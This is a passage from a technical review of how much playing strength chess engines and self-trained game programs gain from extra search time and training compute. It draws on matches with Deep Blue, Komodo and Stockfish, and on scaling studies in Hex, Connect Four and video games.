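All of these gains are far below 100, and even the highest is slightly below the figure from the Swedish list. But they are too uncertain to count as measurements. If Kasparov had won one of the games he lost in 1997, the match score would have been reversed, Deep Blue's estimated rating would have dropped from 2858 to 2742, and the gain per doubling would have dropped from 32 to 9.

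The starting point is just as uncertain, because Moravec assigned Deep Thought II its rating of 2700. If the comparison started instead from the original Deep Thought's rating of 2552, a 1997 strength of 2858 would mean a gain of 62 points for each of the same 4.9 doublings. That is probably too high, since the original machine was weaker and slower than its successor and more than 4.9 doublings separated it from Deep Blue.

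Regan based his ratings on the quality of the moves, so they use more information than ratings based on match scores. He compared each move with the analysis of Rybka 3, a much later engine, and converted the accuracy of play into an Elo rating. The margins in the next table cover two standard errors.

| Machine and event | Machine's score | Rating from the machine's moves | Rating from the opponents' moves |
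|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought, Long Beach, 1988 | 5.5 out of 7 | 2780 ± 230 | 2400 ± 265 |
| Deep Thought, Hannover, 1991 | 2.5 out of 7 | 2205 ± 430 | 2400 ± 265 |
| Deep Blue, Kasparov match, 1996 | 2 out of 6 | 2915 ± 200 | 2610 ± 235 |
| Deep Blue, Kasparov match, 1997 | 3.5 out of 6 | 2850 ± 190 | 2585 ± 260 |

By this measure, Deep Blue played no better in the match it won than in the one it lost, and Kasparov played at much the same level in both, so the change in the result may have been mostly luck. The measure is biased toward moves that resemble an engine's choices, and in both matches it rates Kasparov well below his official rating. Comparing machines with each other avoids some of that bias, but the errors are still too large to establish an improvement. Deep Blue in 1997 comes out 70 points above Deep Thought at Long Beach, with a margin of about 300 points either way, so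 it may not have improved at all or may have gained as much as 370 points.

More games with the same machines would have reduced these errors but not separated the effect of speed from that of other changes. Hsu explained in 1991 that strong players had revised Deep Thought's evaluation function several times without significant improvement, and had sometimes made it worse. He proposed setting its weights by statistical analysis of high-quality games instead. Any rating points Deep Blue gained from the team's work on its chess knowledge before the 1997 match appear in the table as a gain from speed.

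Preparation for a single opponent also matters more in a match than in a rating list. Thompson said that one could gain rating points by studying opponents and preparing openings against them, which he had chosen not to do with Belle. Deep Blue's team knew months in advance whom the machine would face, and Kasparov could adapt his style to a computer. A program's score in such a match depends partly on how well both sides prepared, and nobody knows how many points that preparation was worth.

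The games are still enough to reject a very steep slope. A straight line from Deep Thought II's 2700 at 11 plies to 3400 at 14.5 plies passes through 3100 at 13 plies. A machine of that strength should score about 10 points in twelve games against a 2800 player, but Deep Blue scored 5.5. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large shortfall. Deep Blue never reached the depth for which its designers had predicted 3400, so the result doesn't test their forecast directly, but its rating was clearly not rising fast enough to meet it. Regan concludes that Deep Blue's performance fell between the designers' projection and that of Berliner's team.

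After Deep Blue's match with Kasparov, Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of predictions to see which were almost right and how far off they were. He compared them with extrapolations from nodes examined per second and from the yearly improvement in playing strength. Levy placed Deep Blue among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand, but did not take the match as proof that it was now stronger than Kasparov. He doubted that another match would take place unless the world title was at stake.

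The accuracy of a forecast of a computer champion depends on whether the forecaster meant winning a match or having the higher rating. AI Impacts dates the rating lead to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish list and passed Kasparov's record. The exact year is doubtful because the Swedish ratings come from games between machines. Scherzer and Hyatt's forecast of around 2000 was about six years too early for the rating lead, but three years too late for the match win.

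## Gains per doubling in modern chess engines

By the 2010s, chess enthusiasts could play thousands of games at home between copies of an engine stronger than any human. Many varied search time or node count instead of search depth, so they measured the gain per doubling directly.

In a 2013 experiment, copies of Houdini 3 played each other with a fixed number of nodes per move. The copy searching 4,000 nodes was 303 Elo points stronger than the copy searching 2,000. The gain fell with each later doubling, to 208 points from 16,000 to 32,000 nodes, 136 from 128,000 to 256,000, and 79 from 2 million to 4 million. The eleven doublings added 1,920 points in all.

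Newborn's rule of 100 points per doubling fits this curve only around a million nodes per move. A short experiment could have missed the decline in gains, because the two doublings between 128,000 and 512,000 nodes added almost the same amount, 136 and 134 points.

Also in 2013, Ferreira played 24,000 games between copies of Houdini 1.5a searching to different depths. That year's Candidates Tournament, which selects the world champion's challenger, was used to put the self-play results on the human rating scale. The results are gains per ply rather than per doubling of search speed.

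### Komodo from a fifth of a second to fifty seconds a move

*Doubling of time control* (fastgm, 2016) reports eight matches between two copies of the engine Komodo 9.3, one with twice as much time as the other. The shortest games allowed 10 seconds a side plus a tenth of a second per move, written 10+0.1. Each match had 3,000 games, with the copies playing each of 1,500 openings twice and swapping colours. The last match took about 5,700 hours of computing time.

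As fastgm also recorded the average search depth of each copy, the gain per doubling can be compared with the gain per ply.

| Seconds per game, slower against faster play | Elo gain from the doubling | Extra depth, plies | Elo gain per ply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 against 10 | 144 | 1.96 | 73 |
| 40 against 20 | 133 | 1.98 | 67 |
| 80 against 40 | 112 | 1.85 | 61 |
| 160 against 80 | 101 | 1.95 | 52 |
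| 320 against 160 | 93 | 2.01 | 46 |
| 640 against 320 | 73 | 2.02 | 36 |
| 1,280 against 640 | 59 | 1.91 | 31 |
| 2,560 against 1,280 | 51 | 1.91 | 27 |

In Komodo, later plies did not become fast enough to keep the gain per doubling steady, a possibility the Fritz matches had left open. Each doubling of time added about two plies throughout, which means an effective branching factor of 1.4 to 1.5, so the gain per doubling and the gain per ply both fell by nearly two thirds.

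Komodo's transposition table stayed at 128 megabytes, which may have weakened its play in the slower games. Stockfish's developers tested different table sizes with Stockfish 15.1 in games of 240 seconds. Halving the table barely lowered the engine's rating while the table had plenty of room, but lowered it by about 10 points as the table filled up, and by more than 20 for the smallest tables. If Komodo behaved similarly, a larger table would have added perhaps 10 or 20 points to the slowest doublings, a small part of the 93-point decline.

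### Differences between engines

At the same number of nodes per move, one engine can gain much more from a doubling than another. In a 2021 experiment, Stockfish 8's gain per doubling dropped below 70 Elo points at around a million nodes per move. Houdini 3 was still gaining 79 points between 2 and 4 million. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, a forum member reported that Komodo gained 107 points when its time rose from half a second to one second per move, and 81 from two seconds to four. The gain of a weaker engine, Gaviota, levelled off at about 125.

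In the slowest and best-known match of the Stockfish 8 series, doubling the time from 45 to 90 seconds added only 14 Elo points. The match had only 100 games, so even if three quarters of them were drawn, the 95 per cent range would run from about −20 to +48 points. The true gain could be zero or nearly as large as the gain from Komodo's last doubling.

Stockfish 9 gives a better estimate. *Experiments*, on rebel13.nl, describes matches between two copies of the engine at several speeds, each stated as the time the faster-playing copy had for 40 moves.

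| Time for 40 moves, before doubling | Games | Draws | Elo gain from the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 1,000 | 55% | 109 |
| 30 seconds | 1,000 | 59% | 94 |
| 1 minute | 500 | 61% | 83 |
| 2 minutes | 500 | 63% | 66 |
| 5 minutes | 200 | 65% | 46 |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 61% | 52 |
| 20 minutes | 100 | 67% | 45 |

The last three matches total only 400 games. The estimated gain across them is a little under 50 Elo points per doubling, give or take about 20, which is too imprecise to tell whether the gain was still falling.

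In a direct match between two copies of Stockfish 9, one with 15 seconds and the other with eight times as much, the copy with more time gained 253 points, less than the 286 points from adding up the three separate doublings. Six other direct matches, at four or eight times the time, can be checked in the same way. Five also gave smaller gains than the sums, and the sixth, which had only 100 games, gave a slightly larger one. Komodo's total of 766 points over eight doublings is also a sum, so a direct match between its slowest and fastest copies might have given a smaller gain.

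Matches at fixed depth produced a more irregular curve. Stockfish 9 gained 20 points when its search depth increased from two plies to three, 254 from eight to nine, and about 30 for most plies beyond the twenty-fourth. Its gains rose before they fell, as Althoefer had found in simpler games. An older engine, ProDeo, gained 429 points from its second ply and less than 100 from most plies after its thirteenth.

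Pruning explains much of the difference, since Stockfish examines very few alternatives in a shallow search. When rebel13.nl limited ProDeo and Stockfish 8 to the same depth, ProDeo scored 90 per cent of the points at three plies but only 30 per cent at twelve.

### The forecast of 50 points by 2017

Kai Laskos, a regular on the forum where fastgm posted, had forecast that the gain from a doubling would fall from about 70 points to 50 by 2017. This was accurate for slow games, but in the fast games that enthusiasts often use for testing, the gain was at least twice the forecast. Komodo 9.3, tested in 2016, gained 51 points at the longest time control and 144 at the shortest. Stockfish 9, released in February 2018, gained about 50 with five minutes or more for 40 moves and 109 with 15 seconds.

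Laskos later gave up such general figures. In November 2020, in a discussion with duncan titled *Doubling of time control*, he wrote that the gain depends on the openings, the pool of opponents and how the rating formula treats draws, and has a definite value only once these are fixed.

### A self-trained engine in 2026

Engines such as Houdini and Komodo use alpha-beta search. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) measured the gains of an engine that uses Monte Carlo tree search and a neural network that learned chess by playing itself. Each search follows a promising line to an unexamined position, where the network estimates who will win. The program then updates its estimates for the moves that led there. Evaluating a position with the network takes far more computation than a Stockfish node, so a search and a node are not equivalent.

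Braun played the finished engine against Stockfish 13 limited to a fixed number of nodes. Each match had 100 games from 50 openings. The ratings come from an earlier calibration that rated Stockfish 13 from 1,700 points at 1,000 nodes to 3,230 at 200,000. Without search, the engine's rating was 1,658.

The table shows the rating measured against the opponent that gave the more even score. The gains per doubling are the rating differences divided by 3.32, the number of doublings in a factor of ten. Their margins are calculated from the 95 per cent ranges.

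| Searches per move | Searches run in parallel | Rating (95 per cent range) | Elo gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2,456 (2,400 to 2,512) | – |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,925 (2,875 to 2,977) | 141 ± 23 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 3,114 (3,065 to 3,163) | 57 ± 21 |
| 100,000 | 16 | 3,251 (3,206 to 3,297) | 41 ± 20 |

The drop from 141 points to 57 is much too large to be chance, but the drop from 57 to 41 could easily be. The gains also depend on the opponent. Braun played matches against a second, weaker setting of Stockfish at each search budget, and those matches give gains of 149, 74 and 54 points. The margins in the table exclude any calibration error.

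Running searches in parallel may also have lowered the last two figures. When sixteen searches run at once, each chooses its line before the results of the others are available, so it has less to guide it than if the searches ran in sequence. Braun therefore describes the curve as measuring the engine as people would use it, with the effects of deeper search and parallel running combined. A compressed version of the network, with about a thirteenth of the parameters, ran four searches in parallel at both 10,000 and 100,000 searches per move. It gained 53 points per doubling, which is within the margin of error of the full network's 41.

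### More than 100 points, or almost none

Stockfish's developers have published test results that imply large gains per doubling. At a time control of 10+0.1, making the engine 16 per cent faster added 32 Elo points. Sixteen per cent is about a fifth of a doubling, so at that rate a full doubling would add about 150 points. At 60+0.6, the same speedup added 21 points, or about 97 per doubling.

Extrapolating from a small speedup to a full doubling is risky, but older matches with larger differences also gave a high figure for the short games. At 10+0.1, Stockfish with eight processor threads beat the single-threaded version by 327 Elo points and lost by 66 to a single-threaded version with eight times as much time. Eight times the time therefore added about 393 points, or 131 per doubling. At 60+0.6, a direct match gave 218 points for eight times the time, or 73 per doubling.

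Yet in March 2026, Blass (2026) wrote in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that doubling the speed had once been worth something like 70 points, and that the top engines now gained "almost 0". He gave no engine version, openings or time control. Other forum members were still using the old figures in November 2025, when Ajedrecista worked with 62 and 72 points per doubling to discuss how large a time handicap Stockfish 17.1 could give a very old version. A gain of 496 points takes 256 times as much time at 62 points per doubling, but only 120 times as much at 72.

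Part of the disagreement comes from differences between engine versions. The developers ran a tournament at 5+0.05 between Stockfish versions 7 to 15, with an extra copy of each version under a 20 per cent time handicap. The handicapped copy rated 38 points lower for version 7 and 25 points lower for version 15. That is 118 to 145 points per doubling for version 7 and 76 to 93 for version 15, depending on whether the 20 per cent means time added or time taken away. Newer versions make fewer mistakes in the same time, so extra time has fewer to correct.

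The openings matter even more in slow games. The developers played Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14 and gave the older version between one and eight times as much time, with 71,680 games per match. They ran every match with two sets of openings, one in which White starts with a clear advantage and one with more balanced positions after three moves. The table shows how much Stockfish 14 gained from the extra time.

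| Stockfish 17's time control | Openings | Average Elo gain per doubling, over three doublings | Elo gain from the third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10+0.1 | Unbalanced | 61 | 59 |
| 10+0.1 | Balanced | 41 | 26 |
| 60+0.6 | Unbalanced | 39 | 42 |
| 60+0.6 | Balanced | 21 | 12 |

In the bottom row, the third doubling raised Stockfish 14's time from four to eight minutes a game and added 12 points. The same doubling added 42 points from unbalanced openings. Since Stockfish 14 dates from 2021, a current version that starts from balanced openings and has longer to think may well gain only a few points from another doubling. Blass's remark is plausible under those conditions. The developers' figures of well over 100 points come from ten-second games with older versions.

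A recent version still gains considerably from extra speed when the games are fast and the openings unbalanced. In August 2023, the developers switched off a shortcut for updating the neural network's evaluation, which cut a development version's speed from 1.29 to 0.70 million nodes per second. The slower version lost 68 Elo at 60+0.6, equivalent to 76 Elo per doubling of speed.

### How draws compress the differences

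When fastgm's figures appeared, one forum member objected that they revealed a flaw in the Elo system, because an engine with an hour to think obviously plays better than one with a second. Another replied that the ratings still rose with time and only the differences between them shrank. Both are right, because better moves don't improve the score in games that would have been drawn anyway.

Suppose doubling its time lets an engine win three quarters of the decisive games against its slower copy. The Elo gain then depends on how many games are drawn. The engine gains 191 points if no games are drawn, 89 if half are drawn, 17 if 90 per cent are drawn, and less than 2 if 99 per cent are drawn.

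Real matches can come close to this. In *Time handicap tournament. LC0 and SF11*, mmt (2020) matched two copies of Leela Chess Zero, another engine built around a neural network, and gave one twice as much time. That copy won 30 of the 32 decisive games, drew the other 168, and gained 49 Elo points.

According to the Stockfish documentation, top engines of similar strength now draw nearly all their games from balanced openings, especially at slower time controls and on powerful hardware. In the CCRL list of faster games, 44 per cent of games between engines rated above 2800 were draws, rising to 67 per cent for engines above 3400, according to rebel13.nl.

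Unbalanced openings reduce the number of draws. A stronger engine can win with White and draw with Black, and so win the pair of games. When Stockfish 14 had eight minutes against its opponent's one, 92 per cent of the pairs from balanced openings were tied, compared with 49 per cent of those from unbalanced openings.

The developers also use a rating that leaves out the level pairs:

pair rating = 100 × log₁₀((2W₂ + W₁) / (2L₂ + L₁))

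W₂ is the number of pairs an engine wins 2–0 and W₁ the number it wins 1½–½, and L₂ and L₁ are the numbers of pairs it loses by those scores. The resulting points can be compared with each other, but they are not Elo points.

| Stockfish 17's time control | Openings | Elo gain per doubling | Pair-rating gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10+0.1 | Unbalanced | 61 | 67 |
| 10+0.1 | Balanced | 41 | 64 |
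| 60+0.6 | Unbalanced | 39 | 57 |
| 60+0.6 | Balanced | 21 | 52 |

In the longer games, switching from unbalanced to balanced openings nearly halves the Elo gain per doubling. The switch makes little difference on the pair scale, so most of that loss comes from the additional pairs that end level. Gains on the pair scale are still smaller in the longer games than in the shorter ones, by about a sixth with unbalanced openings and a fifth with balanced ones. Returns per doubling therefore diminish on both scales, but much more steeply in Elo.

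Stockfish 9's gain from extra time also declined when draws are excluded. Between the matches at 15 seconds and at two minutes, the draw rate rose from 55 to 63 per cent, and the copy with more time won about 75 per cent of the decisive games, down from 84.

Compression shrinks the rating gains from better software as well as those from faster hardware. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 395 points above Stockfish 11 in its shortest games, 244 in longer ones and 225 in the longest.

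### The ceiling of perfect play

If chess is a draw with best play, no engine can beat a perfect opponent from a balanced opening. Suppose an engine loses a share p of its games to that opponent and draws the rest. The perfect player then scores (1 + p)/2, which puts it ahead by

D = 400 × log₁₀((1 + p) / (1 − p))

An engine that loses half of its games against a perfect player and draws the rest is 191 Elo points below perfect play. The gap is 35 points if it loses a tenth and 3.5 points if it loses a hundredth. The gains from further doublings cannot add up to more than the remaining gap, so they must approach zero. Unbalanced openings only postpone this, because two perfect players would still tie each pair of games played from the same opening with colors reversed.

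Nobody can measure p, so people estimate the ceiling by extending curves. In the discussion of fastgm's results, Ajedrecista fitted an S-shaped curve to Komodo's total gains. It predicted 33, 20, 11 and 7 points for the next four doublings and a limit 863 points above the fastest copy, only 97 more than Komodo had already gained. But an S-shaped curve always has a limit, and his first version, which had a different one, overestimated Komodo's last total by 195 points. A simple rule in which each doubling adds 86 per cent as much as the one before also roughly matches the data, and it leaves more than 300 points to gain.

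Laskos had estimated from Komodo's results that a doubling would add nothing once the engine reached 3,700 to 3,800 points on the CCRL list. By November 2020, Stockfish 12 was rated about 3,700 in fast games on eight processors, and had lost 13 of 1,390 games. But Stockfish kept improving. Version 18 is 139 points above version 12 in the middle category of game length on the Computer Chess Index, which uses a different scale.

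When duncan and Laskos resumed their discussion that month, Laskos also withdrew the idea of a single highest rating. A complete database of chess positions would never lose from a drawn position, but it might choose among the drawing moves at random and let weak opponents draw. An imperfect engine that set those opponents difficult problems could beat them more often and earn a higher rating. A perfect player that also knew how to trap each opponent could beat imperfect engines repeatedly, and Laskos saw no upper limit to its rating against them.

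## Training compute and playing strength in learned game players

The computation a program uses to choose a move is its *test-time compute*. A program that learns also needs *training compute*, which is used to adjust the numbers inside its neural network before its first game. From 2021, researchers measured how many Elo points each doubling of training compute adds. Over part of the range, ratings again rose linearly with the logarithm of compute.

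### From Elo points to a power law

In the Bradley–Terry model, every player has a positive strength, γ, and its expected score is its own strength divided by the sum of both strengths. A player three times as strong as its opponent scores 3/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent. An Elo rating puts the same strength on a logarithmic scale:

rating = 400 × log₁₀(γ)

Suppose every doubling of compute, C, adds k points. Then

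400 × log₁₀(γ) = k × log₂(C) + constant

Because log₂(C) equals log₁₀(C) / log₁₀(2), and 400 × log₁₀(2) is 120.4, strength grows as a power of compute:

γ ∝ C^(k/120.4)

The exponent is 0.83 at 100 Elo points per doubling, the figure from Newborn's rule and Belle's first matches, and 0.42 at 50 points. A player with ten times its opponent's compute scores 87 per cent in the first case and 72 per cent in the second. An exponent below 1 means that doubling the compute less than doubles the strength, even though the Elo gain per doubling stays constant.

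Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, pointed out that researchers who plotted Elo had sometimes found power laws without noticing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) also connects Elo to power laws, and adds that in a game without draws, strength against a fixed opponent may have no upper limit if nobody knows the best strategy.

### Hex on seven sizes of board

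In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, the method behind DeepMind's self-taught programs for chess, shogi and Go. A neural network produces candidate moves, a tree search improves on them, and the network is trained to match the improved choices, so the next search starts from better candidates.

The models played Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Draws are impossible. Jones chose Hex because a bigger board makes it harder without changing the rules. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had every pair on the same board size play 1,024 games, half with each colour.

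Unlike chess, Hex also has a program that plays perfectly, MoHex, on boards up to 9×9. Jones set MoHex's rating to zero and measured every model by its distance from perfect play.

For each amount of training compute, Jones took the highest rating that any model had reached. The curve is flat near the level of random play, rises in a straight line, and flattens again at perfect play. In the straight section, ten times the compute adds 500 Elo points, whatever the board size. That is 150 points per doubling, so a player scores 70 per cent against an opponent with half the compute. Jones rounds this to two-thirds.

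Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. It also widens the gap between random and perfect play, which reaches about 2,000 Elo points at 9×9. The paper's text gives the increase as 500 points per step, but the fitted curve gives about 270, and only the smaller figure is consistent with a 2,000-point gap at 9×9.

Curves fitted to small boards predicted the curves for larger ones, and the errors shrank quickly as Jones added more board sizes to the fit. The straight part of a single curve doesn't show how close performance is to its maximum. Jones could estimate that from smaller, easier versions of the game, which the chess forecasters didn't have.

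The slope of the curves is less certain than their shape. Elo ratings are based on the assumption that if player A beats B and B beats C, A will also beat C. To check whether this assumption had produced the pattern, Jones rated every model again from games against one top model. The curves kept their shape, but the slope rose to 600 points per tenfold increase in compute, or about 180 per doubling. These ratings were noisier, because a 2,000-point gap means odds of 100,000 to one and each model played only 64,000 games.

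### A contest of random numbers

Jones noticed that a simple contest also produces a score of two-thirds. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two-thirds of the time.

If two players draw random numbers and the highest number wins, a player with n draws beats a player with m draws with probability n/(n + m). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with strength equal to compute, represented here by the number of draws, so the exponent is 1 and a doubling is worth 120.4 Elo points. Jones suggested that a Hex player may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that whoever finds the better strategy wins. Jones considered the agreement between this model and the Hex results "serendipity"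 unless the same pattern was found in other games.

Jones's slope matches the random-number contest less closely than the rounding suggests. Neumann and Gros calculated that Jones's data give an exponent of about 1.3. A player with 1,000 times its opponent's compute would be 1,200 Elo points ahead in the random-number contest but 1,500 points ahead on Jones's slope.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Agents Slow Down* that the best of n independent attempts at a task stands 400 × log₁₀(n/m) Elo points above the best of m, for any continuous distribution of scores. This line is a useful baseline because a steeper slope means that extra compute does more than add attempts. Liu and colleagues found that agents built on language models started above the line and later fell below it. In chess, Komodo 9.3's gains per doubling of time also started above the line and later fell below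 it, though draws lower the later figures.

### Ten times the training for a fifteenth of the search

Jones's main results all used a search of 64 nodes per move. Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes per move for models on the 9×9 board. Each network's rating followed an S-shaped curve as the search grew.

A model with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the test-time compute to reach the same rating. This trade-off held until the search was down to a single node. A factor of 15 is 3.9 doublings. If those doublings are worth the same 500 Elo points that the extra training adds, each doubling of search is worth about 128 points. That is not far below what Braun's chess engine gained per doubling between 100 and 1,000 searches, but the games are different and the similarity may be a coincidence.

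Jones had expected test-time compute to be much cheaper than training compute and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones's eventual explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play across all the positions that might arise.

A developer trains a program once, but the program searches at every move. At Jones's exchange rate, training ten times as long adds nine times the original training compute and cuts the search compute needed for the same playing strength by fourteen-fifteenths. The longer training reduces total compute once the program would otherwise have used about ten times its original training compute on choosing moves. A program that plays one short match won't reach that point, while one that plays millions of games online might.

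### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. They repeated every training run six times and rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents.

| What grows | Exponent, Connect Four | Exponent, Pentago | Elo gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
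| Network size, with ample training | 0.88 | 0.87 | about 105 |
| Training compute, with the best network size for each budget | 0.55 | 0.55 | 66 |

With unlimited training, playing strength grows as network size to the power 0.88. When the network is the best size for the available compute, strength grows as compute to the power 0.55. Together, these imply that the best size grows as compute to the power 0.55/0.88, or about 0.62, so the best network for ten times the compute is about four times as large. The agents' results fitted this prediction well.

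By that rule, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were too small for the compute spent on them, perhaps by a factor of up to 100. But those programs used a different kind of network and played much larger games, so the rule may not apply to them.

The compute exponent Neumann and Gros found is less than half the one from Jones's data. A player with twice its opponent's training compute scores 59 per cent in Connect Four and 70 per cent in Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain the gap, but suggested that it might come from differences between the games or from Jones having varied the depth of the networks as well as their width. Draws, which are possible in Connect Four and Pentago but not in Hex, may also reduce the gains.

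Neumann and Gros also tested whether the slope depended on the choice of opponents. They took a perfect Connect Four solver, made weaker versions by adding randomness to its moves, and rated the agents only from games involving these solvers. The exponent for network size hardly changed.

Larger networks also take longer to evaluate a position. When Neumann and Gros gave all Connect Four agents the same computation per move, the small networks could search up to about 100 times as many positions as the largest. Ratings still rose with size at first, but the largest networks fell below the trend, and this shortfall began at smaller sizes when agents had less computation per move. The gain of about 105 points per doubling of size therefore depends on giving the larger network more computation per move.

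### When larger networks play worse

In the African board game Oware, ratings rose with network size only up to a point, and the largest networks played worse than smaller ones. A large network can represent any strategy that a small one can, so training must have failed to find strategies as good as those the smaller networks used. In 2022 Neumann and Gros suspected that the cause was the format in which the network received the position.

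Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found the same reversal in checkers and proposed a different cause. Zipf's law describes lists in which the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the first, as with words in English. They counted the positions that arose during training in Connect Four and Pentago and found that the nth most common position appeared in proportion to 1/n^α, with α between 0.8 and 1.0. Random play produced nearly the same curve, so the pattern comes mostly from the branching of the game, since every game passes through the opening position and few share any particular later one.

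According to one theory, language models learn tasks in order of frequency, which would turn a power law in frequency into a power law in performance. To test this idea on games, Neumann and Gros varied the randomness of trained agents' move choices. The frequency curve and the slope of rating against network size changed together. They consider the link causal because the added randomness did not make the moves worse over this range of randomness. But the relation was not linear, as the theory implies it should be for language models.

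Their explanation for the Oware and checkers results is that captures lead many different games to the same few endings, which become some of the most frequent positions. The larger Oware networks predicted the outcome of these endings better than the small ones did, but were worse at early positions. During training, the largest network's errors on early positions fell and then rose. Better predictions for endings don't make up for worse ones early in the game, because a search can usually solve a simple ending without help from the network.

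Removing the late positions from the training data did not fix the problem, so the explanation is incomplete at best. A ceiling at perfect play cannot explain the reversal, because Oware agents trained with other settings reached higher ratings.

### Predictions tested at 100 times the compute

A forecast is a stronger test than a line fitted to past results. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues tested forecasts at Google DeepMind using two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The agents never played each other, so the researchers compared each pair on the same 1,024 levels and counted the agent with more reward on each level as the winner. They then used a Bradley–Terry fit to convert the results into Elo ratings.

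A line fitted to the Elo ratings predicted the results of larger runs far better than a line fitted to the average rewards. In Craftax, the reward line did not fit even the runs used to draw it. Rewards can jump when an agent learns one valuable skill, while the ratings depend only on which agent did better.

The team fitted its lines to training runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, then trained agents using 10 and 100 times as many operations as the largest of those runs.

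| Game | Training compute, operations | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10¹⁸ | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| Starpilot | 10¹⁹ | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ | 2,267 | 2,186 |

Both forecasts for the largest runs were about 80 points too high. Network size may explain part of the shortfall, because the team tried several sizes at 10¹⁸ operations but only the size its formula recommended at 10¹⁹. If we compare only the recommended sizes, the last tenfold increase in compute added 210 points in Starpilot, where the line predicted 241, and 123 in Craftax, where it predicted 224. The gains from compute may be starting to shrink, but a single larger budget in each game can't establish that.

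Craftax also showed a small reversal. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, lost to it at three times that budget, and was ahead again at 10¹⁵. Around the middle budget, the agents were learning to enter a dungeon and giving up fights that had previously earned them rewards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that replacing one skill with another requires no extra capacity. The smaller network then has the advantage, because it can practise on more of the game for the same compute.

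| Game | What doubles | Elo gain per doubling | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Belle, 1982) | Search speed | 100 | 0.83 |
| Contest of random numbers | Draws | 120 | 1.00 |
| Hex | Training compute | 150 | 1.25 |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Training compute | 66 | 0.55 |
| Oware | Training compute | 45 | 0.37 |
| Starpilot | Training compute | 73 | 0.60 |
| Craftax | Training compute | 67 | 0.56 |

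The straight line appears across these games, but its slope varies, so a forecaster would have to measure the slope for each game and training method.

### Chess without search

Jones's trade-off between training and search ends when the search is down to a single node. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) explored that limit in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to reproduce those estimates. To choose a move, the network scores each legal move once and plays the one with the highest score.

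The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. The ratings may differ because people resign lost positions that the network would fail to win, because programs punish its tactical mistakes more reliably, or because the two groups of players have incompatible ratings. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid calling such networks grandmasters, because nobody has tested them at the slow time controls of serious tournaments.

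Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament in which networks played with and without search.

| Player | Search | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | None | 2299 |
| AlphaZero, move-choosing network alone | None | 1777 |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, move-choosing network alone | None | 2292 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2858 |
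| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 |

Search with 400 simulations added 693 Elo points to AlphaZero and 566 to Leela. If a single network evaluation counts as one simulation, 400 simulations are 8.6 doublings, so the gains average 80 and 65 points per doubling. In Go, search added about 2,000 points to AlphaGo Zero, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

The transformer played without search and finished only 171 points behind AlphaZero with search, so training had replaced a good deal of search. But the transformer learned from Stockfish's searches, which would have taken a single processor about 8,900 days, so much of the search took place before the game. Even during games, the researchers used Stockfish to choose between moves when the network rated several of them almost certain to win, because the network sometimes played aimlessly and failed to win from winning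 positions. The transformer also finished 412 points below Stockfish, and Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether a larger network would close the gap.

The three network sizes give only a rough idea of how the gain per doubling changes with size. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 60 Elo points per doubling, and going from 136 million to 270 million added 40. The margins of error are wide enough that the true gain could have been constant.

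Adding layers may help more if the network learns to look ahead. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) compares a plain transformer with a network that also learns to predict the coming positions, both trained on 100,000 games. Going from 4 layers to 16 lowered the transformer's accuracy in choosing the right move from 37 to 35 per cent, but raised the other network's from 43 to 52 per cent. This is a small training set by the standards of Ruoss and colleagues, whose larger networks also did badly when trained on few games.

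Miłosz and colleagues describe Chessformer, a transformer from the Leela project, as the strongest chess network that plays without search. It too learned from the results of searches. They trained it further by having it play itself without search, which raised its accuracy on 100,000 chess puzzles from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent and left its playing strength the same or slightly higher. A version they trained only on puzzles improved most at puzzles but lost about 260 Elo points in games. Puzzle accuracy and playing strength also diverged, though less, in the 2024 tournament, where the transformer solved 95.4 per cent of puzzles, against 95.6 for AlphaZero with search, but finished 171 points behind it.

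## Comparison with scaling laws for language models

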